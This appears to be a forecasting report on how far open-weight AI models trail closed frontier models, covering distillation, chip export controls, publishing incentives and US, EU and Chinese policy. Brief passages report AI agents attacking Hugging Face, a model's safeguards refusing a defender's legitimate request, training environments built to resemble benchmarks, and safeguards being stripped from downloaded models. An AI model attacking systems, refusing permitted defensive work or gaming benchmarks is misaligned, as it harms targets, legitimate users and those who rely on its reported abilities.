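Laboratories behind the frontier learn a great deal from those ahead. Laboratories publish papers, researchers talk to one another, and anyone can see from a product on sale that its method works, and so know where to look. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. Several laboratories also had reasoning models within months of o1, in some cases with several times less compute.

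Cloutier and colleagues see a cycle in which a closed laboratory finds something new and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. On their tests, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of an era of models that work as agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but this rests on three eras and on their choice of models and tests for each. Open models took 6 months to match GPT-5.2, the other leading closed model at the start of the latest era, so the halving is less regular than it looks.

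Closed developers can copy from open ones too, however, by reading DeepSeek's papers and examining its weights. Developers that copy also still need to run experiments. Epoch found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving its own models during that time.

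Some followers invent better methods themselves. DeepSeek developed a more efficient form of attention (the part of the model that relates words to one another) and GRPO, a widely copied training algorithm. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to try risky ideas that save compute. But it takes compute to find out whether an idea works on large models, and most of the biggest advances, including modern language models based on the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Some advances also help large training runs more than small ones, which favours whoever has the most chips. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

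Staff moves probably don't favour followers much either. People have left OpenAI for Mistral, but the leading labs tend to pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch estimates that the difference is about twofold after adjusting for prices. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

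Better data probably explains more. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and a gain of 10 times a year over that period would make V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Their architectures aren't different enough to account for that. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text they filter heavily, and often generate, to teach models the skills they want. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

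Open developers benefit most where good data is public. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects open models to stay close behind closed ones in coding, because anyone can train on the code on GitHub and a computer can check whether a program works. This fits the newest version of the Artificial Analysis index, where open models trail by much less in coding than in science.

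### Cheap reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. Laboratories use it to teach reasoning, and at first this took little compute. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch AI estimates 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3 and 3.5 × 10^24 for R1, so the extra training took about 6% more compute. R1 scores almost seven points higher than V3 on the ECI.

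That helped followers a lot in early 2025 because they could add the newest ability to a model they already had. It may help them less now because closed developers spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice environments in which models learn to use software or carry out long tasks, and every follower needs its own environments. Reasoning models also cost more to run because they write much more text for each answer, and figures for training compute don't include that cost.

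Reinforcement learning can also make a follower look closer to the frontier than it is. Cloutier and colleagues note that a developer can build practice environments that closely resemble a public benchmark. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

### How distillation works

Distillation saves a follower from having to discover everything by trial and error. In general terms, it goes like this:

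1. The developer collects questions and tasks that cover the skills it wants.
2. A stronger model, the "teacher", answers them, ideally showing its working.
3. The developer throws out bad answers where it has some way of checking them.
4. It trains its own model, the "student", to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time, adjusting the weights so that the teacher's next token becomes more probable.
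5. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, starting from a student that already succeeds fairly often.

In the strict sense, distillation trains a student model on the probability that a teacher model assigned to each possible token. Customers of a closed model generally see only its text, so people who accuse a company of distilling Claude or GPT mean that the company trained on the text of the model's answers.

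Distillation is an ordinary technique, and developers routinely use it on their own models. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train versions of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models, and published the results:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
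| Qwen student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's ability in mathematics but very little in science, which was measured on a test where guessing scores 25%. Narrow skills pass to the student much more easily than broad knowledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro is strong at coding and weak on hard science and obscure facts. That profile would fit a model that had learned partly from a stronger one, but it would also fit any model whose developer had less compute and concentrated on coding, so it doesn't show that Moonshot distilled anything.

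### How much distillation is worth

Evidence on how much compute distillation saves is limited. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, but it was a small model with a much narrower range of uses. Olmo 3, a recent research model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only part of its training method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation in that case. From such evidence, Epoch's author guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" but doesn't close it.

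If "several" means three, the guess fits the record fairly well. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models and found a sixfold yearly gain, which gives a lag of 16 months behind GPT-5. Dividing the compute ratio by three shortens the lag to 9 months, close to the 8.4 months Kimi K2.6 took. Distillation could therefore explain the difference between the slower estimates of progress and the faster catch-up. But a 32-fold yearly gain from better data and copied methods would give the same lag, and so would a smaller gain combined with training towards the tests.

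### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax may have collected up to 100 billion tokens this way, according to Epoch AI. For comparison, about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. Lambert judged that 100 billion could make a real difference to a model's post-training.

The accusations grew in the autumn. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November, says that in September Anthropic counted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation. Anthropic blamed several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people linked to Moonshot.

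Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains came from original changes to the architecture. Several other leading Chinese laboratories also reject the general claim, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements concluded that Chinese models do learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian news report.

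Some Chinese developers probably trained on American models' answers, but it is much less clear how much they gained. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its attributions. A count of exchanges doesn't show how many of the answers a developer trained on, or how much better its model became. Moonshot's denial doesn't rule out such training, because a company can get most of its improvement from a new architecture and still train partly on a rival's answers.

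In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. If distillation matters a lot, such defences should slow the followers down, and there are some signs that they have. The Reuters report quotes unnamed people who say safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. One of them says Moonshot has begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. That makes the denial harder to accept at face value and suggests why the defences may not work for long. A follower needs only one strong model to distil from, and four or five companies now sell one.

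The slowdown hasn't yet shown up in the leading open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it was released in November. But Moonshot presumably gathered most of the model's training data before October, so models released in early 2027 will be a better test.

### Hidden reasoning

Closed developers also defend against distillation by hiding a model's working. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before its final answer, and those words are the most useful part for training a student model because they contain the method as well as the result. OpenAI and others now show customers little of this text or only a disguised version. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek is struggling with this problem.

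The loss may be smaller than it seems, because open reasoning models show their working in full. DeepSeek trained its distilled Qwen models on R1's output, and a developer today could use a far better open-weight model for this. Where a program can check the final answer, a model can find its own method through reinforcement learning. Hidden reasoning probably holds open models back most on problems that they can't yet solve and that no program can grade, such as scientific judgement or long professional tasks.

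Closed developers can also keep their best model to themselves or sell it only to selected customers. Followers then have no model at that level to distill from. This would lengthen their lag most under the rule that counts unreleased models as part of the frontier.

### Chips

The United States has required licences for exports of Nvidia's H100 chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers have partly made up for this by renting chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department is trying to stop them with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to The Business Times, the rule requires a licence for arrangements that give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s in data centres outside the United States. It also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

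That threshold is low for a frontier developer. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision for training. If a developer gets 40% of that, 750 chips would take more than seven months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5, with none left over for experiments. K3.1 Pro is a much larger model and probably took far more compute to train.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains mostly on chips it rents abroad. It has been releasing a major model about every six months. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has also dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information.

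Z.ai is already behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of Reuters' sources attributes part of the delay to better defences against distillation and says the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. These accounts all come from unnamed people, and companies that want looser rules have some reason to stress the damage. But Tom's Hardware relays a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, which suggests the rule has affected rentals.

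The rule probably came too late to change much by 1 January. Companies that were already renting out this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Any open-weight model released this month will have had most of its training before November.

The formula gives a rough idea of the effect over a longer period. A follower's compute normally grows while it catches up. If that compute grows by a factor of h each year, the lag becomes ln(R) / (ln(g) + ln(h)), where R is the leader's compute divided by what the follower has on the day of the leader's release. With illustrative values of 20 for R, 16 for g and 2 for h, the lag is 10.4 months. If new controls stop the follower's compute from growing at all, h is 1 and the lag rises to 13 months. If they also halve the compute it already has, the lag reaches 16 months.

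Followers can reduce the effect in several ways. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, though large rentals in Europe would presumably need the same licences. Greater efficiency can also replace some chips. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion, but nobody independent appears to have confirmed that yet.

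### Huawei's alternative

Chinese chips are the obvious substitute, but they are still much weaker. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200:

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-bit operations per second | 2 × 10^15 | 35 to 50 × 10^15 |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 19 to 22 TB/s |

By these figures, one Nvidia chip does as much arithmetic as about 17 to 25 Huawei chips. A developer can connect more Huawei chips, but that takes more electricity, and China can produce only a limited number of advanced chips.

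Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek is now moving its code from Nvidia's programming tools to Huawei's. One US-based researcher told the *Financial Times* at the time of the delay that it was only "a matter of time" before Chinese chipmakers caught up. Epoch AI expects that to take longer than two or three years, and thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much before then.

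### Closed models that do research

Finally, the lag could lengthen because closed laboratories use their own models to speed up research. They get the best models first, can run more copies of them, and can use unreleased versions. If this makes their researchers much more productive, their lead will grow even if the compute ratio stays the same. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

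How far this could go depends on whether better models lead to ever faster progress. Economists and AI researchers describe this with a number for the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and if it is below 1, the process slows down. Epoch AI reports estimates both above and below 1. If the most valuable advances appear only in very large training runs, even excellent automated researchers would have to wait for chips.

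Followers can also use AI for research. They can download a model that is a few months old and buy access to many of the newest ones, which keeps them from falling too far behind in research tools unless the closed laboratories stop selling access to their best models.

### Forecasts of a wider gap

Several people already expect the gap to grow. Tang Jie of Zhipu said early in 2026 that it might "actually be widening". Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could reach nine months, up from the three to six that Mozilla estimated in September, but gives no calculation. For comparison, with a g of 16, a follower is nine months behind when it has an eighth of the leader's compute.

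Earlier warnings have a mixed record. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's best on important benchmarks. But those benchmarks mostly measured skills other than cyber. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, within Amodei's range.

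## Why developers publish or withhold weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each make the answer Yes by publishing the weights of their best model, but none of them shows any sign of doing so. A forecaster therefore has to estimate, for each developer, both the chance that it will have a good enough model by 1 January and the chance that it would then publish the weights in time. Anthropic's chance of having such a model is close to 1, but its chance of publishing the weights is close to 0. Moonshot is much less likely to have a good enough model, but much more likely to publish the weights if it does.

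A developer at the frontier gives up more by publishing its weights than one a few months behind, so a company that has always published may stop once it catches up. The second estimate therefore can't be based on past openness alone.

### What a developer gains

Free weights attract people who would otherwise build on someone else's model. OpenAI gave this reason in August 2025 when it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman wanted to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible" and to have them build on American technology. After DeepSeek's success that January, he had admitted that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness.

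Alibaba has gone furthest in this direction. Its Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026, according to *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, a Mint article by partners at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose interests favour open models. Downloads bring in no money by themselves, but few closed products have spread so widely.

Companies that sell chips or cloud services can profit from a model's use no matter who made it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in a July 2026 post that AI would "be built by every country" (reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Microsoft, Nvidia, Other US Tech Giants Champion Open Weight AI Models*, 2026). Each of those countries would need chips. In March, Nvidia had announced plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), from the Chinese business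 outlet Yicai. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also put about $800 million into Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October.

Amazon is in a similar position because it rents out computing power. It signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which says open weights create competition in "cloud chips, applications, and services" as well as among models. It then published Ergo this autumn. Neither Nvidia's nor Amazon's models are close to the frontier. If they reached it, the two companies would have less reason than most to stop publishing, since a better open model would help them sell more computing.

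A company can also publish a model to push down a market leader's prices. 吕 interprets Meta's Llama releases this way, saying that free models reduce what closed rivals can charge. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gives a different reason, that open source empowers people and keeps power from becoming concentrated.

Meta's conduct fits the commercial explanation better. In April 2026 it again had a model near the frontier, Muse Spark, but withheld the weights. In July it signed the letter praising open weights, and in August it published Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal device. Meta may well keep publishing models, but Zuckerberg's support for openness is weak evidence that it will publish its best one.

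Smaller developers have another reason to publish, because customers who have barely heard of them may hesitate to depend on their servers. The letter's signatories, who also include Mistral, say customers want to avoid being "locked into a single provider". A bank that has downloaded Mistral Large 4 can keep its data on its own machines and continue using the model if Mistral closes. Mistral can still sell access to the model on its own servers.

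### What it gives up

Once the weights are public, any company with servers can sell the model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among these companies, and argues that their competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Only the developer paid for the training, so the other companies can make a profit at a price that leaves the developer with a loss.

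An open developer still has some power over its prices. DeepSeek raised its price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August 2026, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price. However, a host that can run the same model for less is free to undercut DeepSeek.

Moonshot may lose less to such hosts than it seems. Three days after launching Kimi K3 in July, it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing power, according to a Yicai headline. A company that can't serve all its customers loses little when some go elsewhere. Moonshot also doesn't want to compete only on price. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said that people shouldn't label open or Chinese models as cheap. This report covers four leading Moonshot models from this year, K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro, and the company has published the weights of all four.

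OpenAI and Anthropic have much more revenue to protect. Both filed confidentially this summer to go public, at valuations near $1 trillion. 吕 argues that these valuations depend on charging high prices for closed models, and that investors would have to rethink them if open models caught up.

OpenAI's solution has been to publish a weaker model. Its president, Greg Brockman, called gpt-oss "complementary to the other products that we release". Goldman reports that Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said OpenAI had built it only from publicly known components, so rivals would learn little from it. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores nine points higher on the ECI, and withheld its weights. State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* places gpt-oss "a tier below the frontier" and doesn't count it as the return to open frontier models that its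 writers had predicted.

Alibaba has moved from publishing weights towards withholding them. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that Alibaba kept its top model closed this spring, supposedly for the first time, though the older Qwen3-Max was also closed. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing, which suggests that Alibaba was making a business decision rather than following a government order. Alibaba has since released its newest flagship without weights, according to Ding and Anderson's November Bloomberg report, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba also rents out cloud computing, so having a cloud business doesn't guarantee that a developer will publish its flagship's weights.

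Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba have all published models while withholding their best. Moonshot and DeepSeek are the main exceptions among developers with strong models, and neither has yet had a model that was clearly the best in the world. If Moonshot's next model is clearly the best, forecasters should therefore put the chance that Moonshot publishes it somewhat below what its record suggests.

### The wait between service and download

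A developer that means to publish may still sell access first. The table shows how long some of them have waited.

| Model | First offered | Weights published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | Same day | None |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Between late July and mid-September | About 11 to 58 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 11 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | No firm date | Early November 2026 | Unknown |
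| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Not published | More than 7 months so far |

The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) gives K3's launch date, but the release date of its weights is less certain. Raschka counted 95 days between the release of the closed model that K3 matched and the release of K3. If that closed model was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in late April, the weights came out in late July, about 11 days after the launch. If it was Claude Fable 5, from early June, they came out in mid-September, nearly two months after the launch. The first possibility fits better with Moonshot's 11-day wait for K3.1 Pro, but that is only suggestive.

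People could download Mistral Large 4 by early November, but there is no firm date for the first paid access, so it is unknown how long Mistral held the weights back.

The longer a developer waits between putting a model on sale and making it downloadable, the more likely 1 January is to fall within that wait. Suppose a developer launches a flagship every six months, and 1 January is equally likely to fall anywhere in that cycle. The chance that its newest model is on sale but not yet downloadable on the day is 6% with an 11-day wait and 32% with a 58-day wait. If that happens, the judge has to use an older model, possibly from another developer.

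If DeepSeek had sold V3 for 11 days before publishing the weights, people could not have downloaded it until 6 January 2025, and the judges would have had to rely on Phi-4 for the 1 January question. V3 was probably the reason for that year's Yes, so an ordinary sales delay could have changed the answer.

Developers may wait longer before they publish weights, because a few weeks of exclusive sales are worth more when the model is better and because they have begun to do more safety work first. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 for security risks and warned organisations about faults in their systems before it released the weights in August.

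### The safety dispute

People who want to withhold the most capable models point out that users can often easily remove a downloaded model's safeguards, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and that nobody can take the copies back.

The companies that defend open weights acknowledge in their letter that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The disagreement is about how much harm follows and whether withholding weights prevents it.

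In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent, which also publishes models, said in November that models' abilities in hacking, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a threshold where people could do real harm.

Anthropic opposes blanket bans on open-weight models, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports. But Amodei wants compulsory government reviews of both open and closed models before release, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. A model that failed its review would presumably not be released.

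The first reply is that secrecy has risks too. The letter's signatories say people can breach or misuse closed models, which can also fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". With open weights, researchers anywhere can look for faults and build safeguards. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and argues that, for now, government limits on open models are more dangerous than the models themselves.

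Defenders also need good models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company tried to analyse the attack with Claude Fable 5, but the model's safeguards did not recognise that Hugging Face was defending itself. The company then used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", its head of machine learning told CNBC in a story carried by Formosa Deportiva, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. This is a good argument for strong open models, but GLM-5.2 was not at the frontier. Closed developers could also meet the need by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos, provided the vetting is done before an attack.

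The last reply is that rivals will publish anyway, so one company's restraint achieves little. This argument is strong for a developer whose model is no better than what people can already download, but weak for the leader. Hedlin reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. By withholding its model, the leader gives defenders roughly that long to fix the faults the model can find.

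Chinese developers have started to publish models with the most dangerous skills reduced, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that this was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. Someone who downloads the model and has the right data can train some of the missing skills back in.

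This compromise probably makes developers more likely to publish models they might otherwise have withheld, and it lowers a model's score on a general index only slightly. A judge who put a lot of emphasis on hacking skills would see a larger gap between open and closed models.

### The American debate

Kimi K3 started the argument in Washington. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Officials also discussed a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. They put these ideas on hold after the industry objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the *New York Times*.

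Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published the letter on 24 July as part of those objections. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and the letter now has more than 200 signatories, including Amazon and Mistral. Raymond (2026) found in *OpenAIやGoogle、「オープンウェイトAI規制反対」の共同書簡に署名 Anthropicだけ参加見送り* that Anthropic was the only major American AI developer that had not signed. Anthropic is still not among the signatories.

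The signatories ask lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund computing power and shared data for researchers, but they do not commit to publishing anything. OpenAI signed even though, according to the *Times*, it had pressed the White House to restrict its Chinese rivals. It still sells its best models only as a service.

At a meeting on 4 August, the White House told AI companies how it would test new models. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, developers can volunteer certain models for government review in the 30 days before release. According to The Straits Times, officials said they would test closed American models with the most advanced hacking capabilities, but not Chinese open-weight models. American open-weight models are also exempt. But 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, adds that open models may have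 to be tested later if their capabilities increase sharply. All of this comes from unnamed people at or near the meeting, and the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

In Congress, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Legis1 lists as H.R. 10152, would help open models more than hinder them. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. The Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026) sets out what the Commerce Department would have to do:

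- find and address whatever keeps people from using American open models;
- assess the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", including censorship, data security and help with weapons;
- publish comparisons of those models with American ones on cost, performance and use.

Nothing in that summary would stop anyone from publishing or downloading a Chinese model. The bill will also lapse if it hasn't become law by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

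Two other proposals would restrict the US government's use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models and software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would similarly restrict the Defense Department, and would also cover "derivative models" fine-tuned or distilled from a Chinese one. Zhou expects American companies with government customers to avoid Chinese models as a result. That would make publishing weights less rewarding for Moonshot or DeepSeek, though most of their users are probably not American contractors.

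The US government has few ways to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints". The obvious chokepoint is the supply of chips.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats open models leniently until they become very capable. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt from this requirement if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free and open-source licence, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

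The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Kimi K2.5 is probably below that threshold, but Llama 3.1 405B is well above it, and an open model at today's frontier would almost certainly be above it too. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents.

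These duties don't forbid publication, but reducing a risk is hard when users can remove the safeguards. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask the developer to withdraw a model, though that wouldn't remove the copies people already have. A cautious company might delay a release, weaken the model or bar Europeans from using it. Mistral, the leading European developer of open models, would find the rules hardest to avoid.

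### China's draft limits

Chinese policy matters most, because Chinese companies have published every leading open-weight model since DeepSeek-V3. In July China's commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on the most advanced models, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Ten days later Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI in a speech that also stressed security and control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warned against focusing only on the call for openness, and concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

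In the draft that followed on 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The public could comment until 15 November. The draft leans towards openness because the commerce ministry's announcement excludes technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers (商务部, 2026). Until the new catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there.

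谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's explanation of how the final rules would work:

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Exporting AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Banned |
| Exporting AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Restricted, so it needs a licence |
| Publishing restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, granted more or less on filing |
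| Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad | Needs a licence |
| Selling foreigners access to a restricted model through an app or API | Not covered |

So far the registration rule has hardly slowed developers. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The claim comes from a social media account of the state broadcaster, which has an interest in making the policy look mild. But Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the rule began, on the schedule it had promised.

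The draft still makes release riskier for developers. A company would need a licence to publish a restricted model, but not to sell access to it. The licence is automatic for now, but officials could later refuse one or attach conditions without a new law. The ban on malicious-code technology could also cover a general model that writes good malware, depending on where the ministry sets the technical thresholds. According to Ding and Anderson, models that officials deem "world-leading" could also face limits on overseas deployment. Those are the models that could make the yearly answer Yes under a strict rule.

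In July Transpacifica named two warning signs of such limits: closed-only models from companies that used to publish their best ones, and open models with government-required restrictions. Alibaba's newest Qwen fits the first, although Alibaba was already moving toward closed models. The reduced hacking skills of K3.1 Pro and Hy4 resemble the second, but there is no public evidence that officials ordered the changes.

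### What could change the answer

| Measure | Latest known status | 1 January 2027 | 2028 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's revised export catalogue | Draft, with registration already required | Could hold back a December release | Could stop or weaken the best Chinese releases |
| US sanctions on Chinese developers | Considered in July, no blacklist by mid-October | Almost no effect | Could cut the income that pays for open models |
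| US tests for open models | Exempt, possibly only at first | Almost no effect | Could delay American releases by weeks |
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | In force | Almost no effect | Could delay releases or keep them out of Europe |
| US support for open models | One bill through a subcommittee | None | Could bring stronger American releases |

Almost nothing on this list can change the result for 2027. Other people already have copies of K3.1 Pro, and no government can remove them all, so politics can't change the answer under a rule the model already satisfies, such as the six-month lag. A stricter rule would require a better model to be released this month. A sudden policy change in Beijing could prevent that, though there is no sign of one.

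For 2028, China's catalogue matters more than everything else in the table, because the five Chinese companies that led the open models this year all answer to the same government. If each company independently had a 20% chance of withholding its best model, the chance that all five would do so is about 0.03%. Adding a 10% chance that Beijing stops all five at once raises that to slightly over 10%. These figures are only illustrative, but the shared risk makes up most of the total in any such calculation.

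If the Chinese releases stopped, the best open models would come from Mistral, Amazon, Nvidia and start-ups such as Reflection AI. Going by Ergo's lag, open models would probably fall several months further behind at first.

American policy could shorten the lag between closed and open models again. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving leading laboratories legal protection to cooperate against theft and distillation, which antitrust law might otherwise prevent. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a fixed schedule, after independent tests. Closed developers want that protection, so they are more likely to accept this trade than to publish out of goodwill. They could still keep their newest model and publish an older one, which might satisfy a rule that allows a six-month lag but not one that requires first place.

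## Turning the evidence into a probability

### Earlier forecasts for the yearly question

A copy of RyanBeck and colleagues' page from 27 December 2024 shows a 15% chance of a frontier open-source model on 1 January 2025, 25% for 2026 and 30% for 2028. These figures appear under the heading "Me", which normally shows a visitor's own forecasts, but the software that stored the page had made none, so they are almost certainly the community's combined figures. On a linked Metaculus question, 18 people gave 20%, apparently for 2025, which is consistent with that reading.

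Most of the forecasts behind those figures are older than the copy. Metaculus combines users' latest forecasts and gives recent ones more weight, so the 15% mixes opinions from the preceding weeks and months. DeepSeek's V3 is probably why the answer was Yes. It was published only the day before the copy was made, and most of the 80 forecasters can't have taken it into account.

An event with a 15% chance happens about one time in seven, so the Yes doesn't show that 15% was wrong. If the same people had given 15% to twenty separate questions, about three should have resolved Yes, and anything from one to six would have been unremarkable. Open Philanthropy (2023) analyzed Metaculus's AI forecasts on 69 resolved questions, and it cites an earlier analysis of 64 that found only inconclusive evidence of bias. The yearly series has only two scored results, which are too few to judge whether its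 forecasts are biased.

The forecasters did well on the 2024 item. The copy shows a community baseline score of 91.8, on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. That score implies an average of 5% or 6% for Yes, and the answer was No. Over the two years, the community gave the actual results a combined probability of about 0.94 × 0.15, or 14%. Someone who always said 50% would have given them 25%, which is better, but by a ratio of less than two to one, so the evidence is weak.

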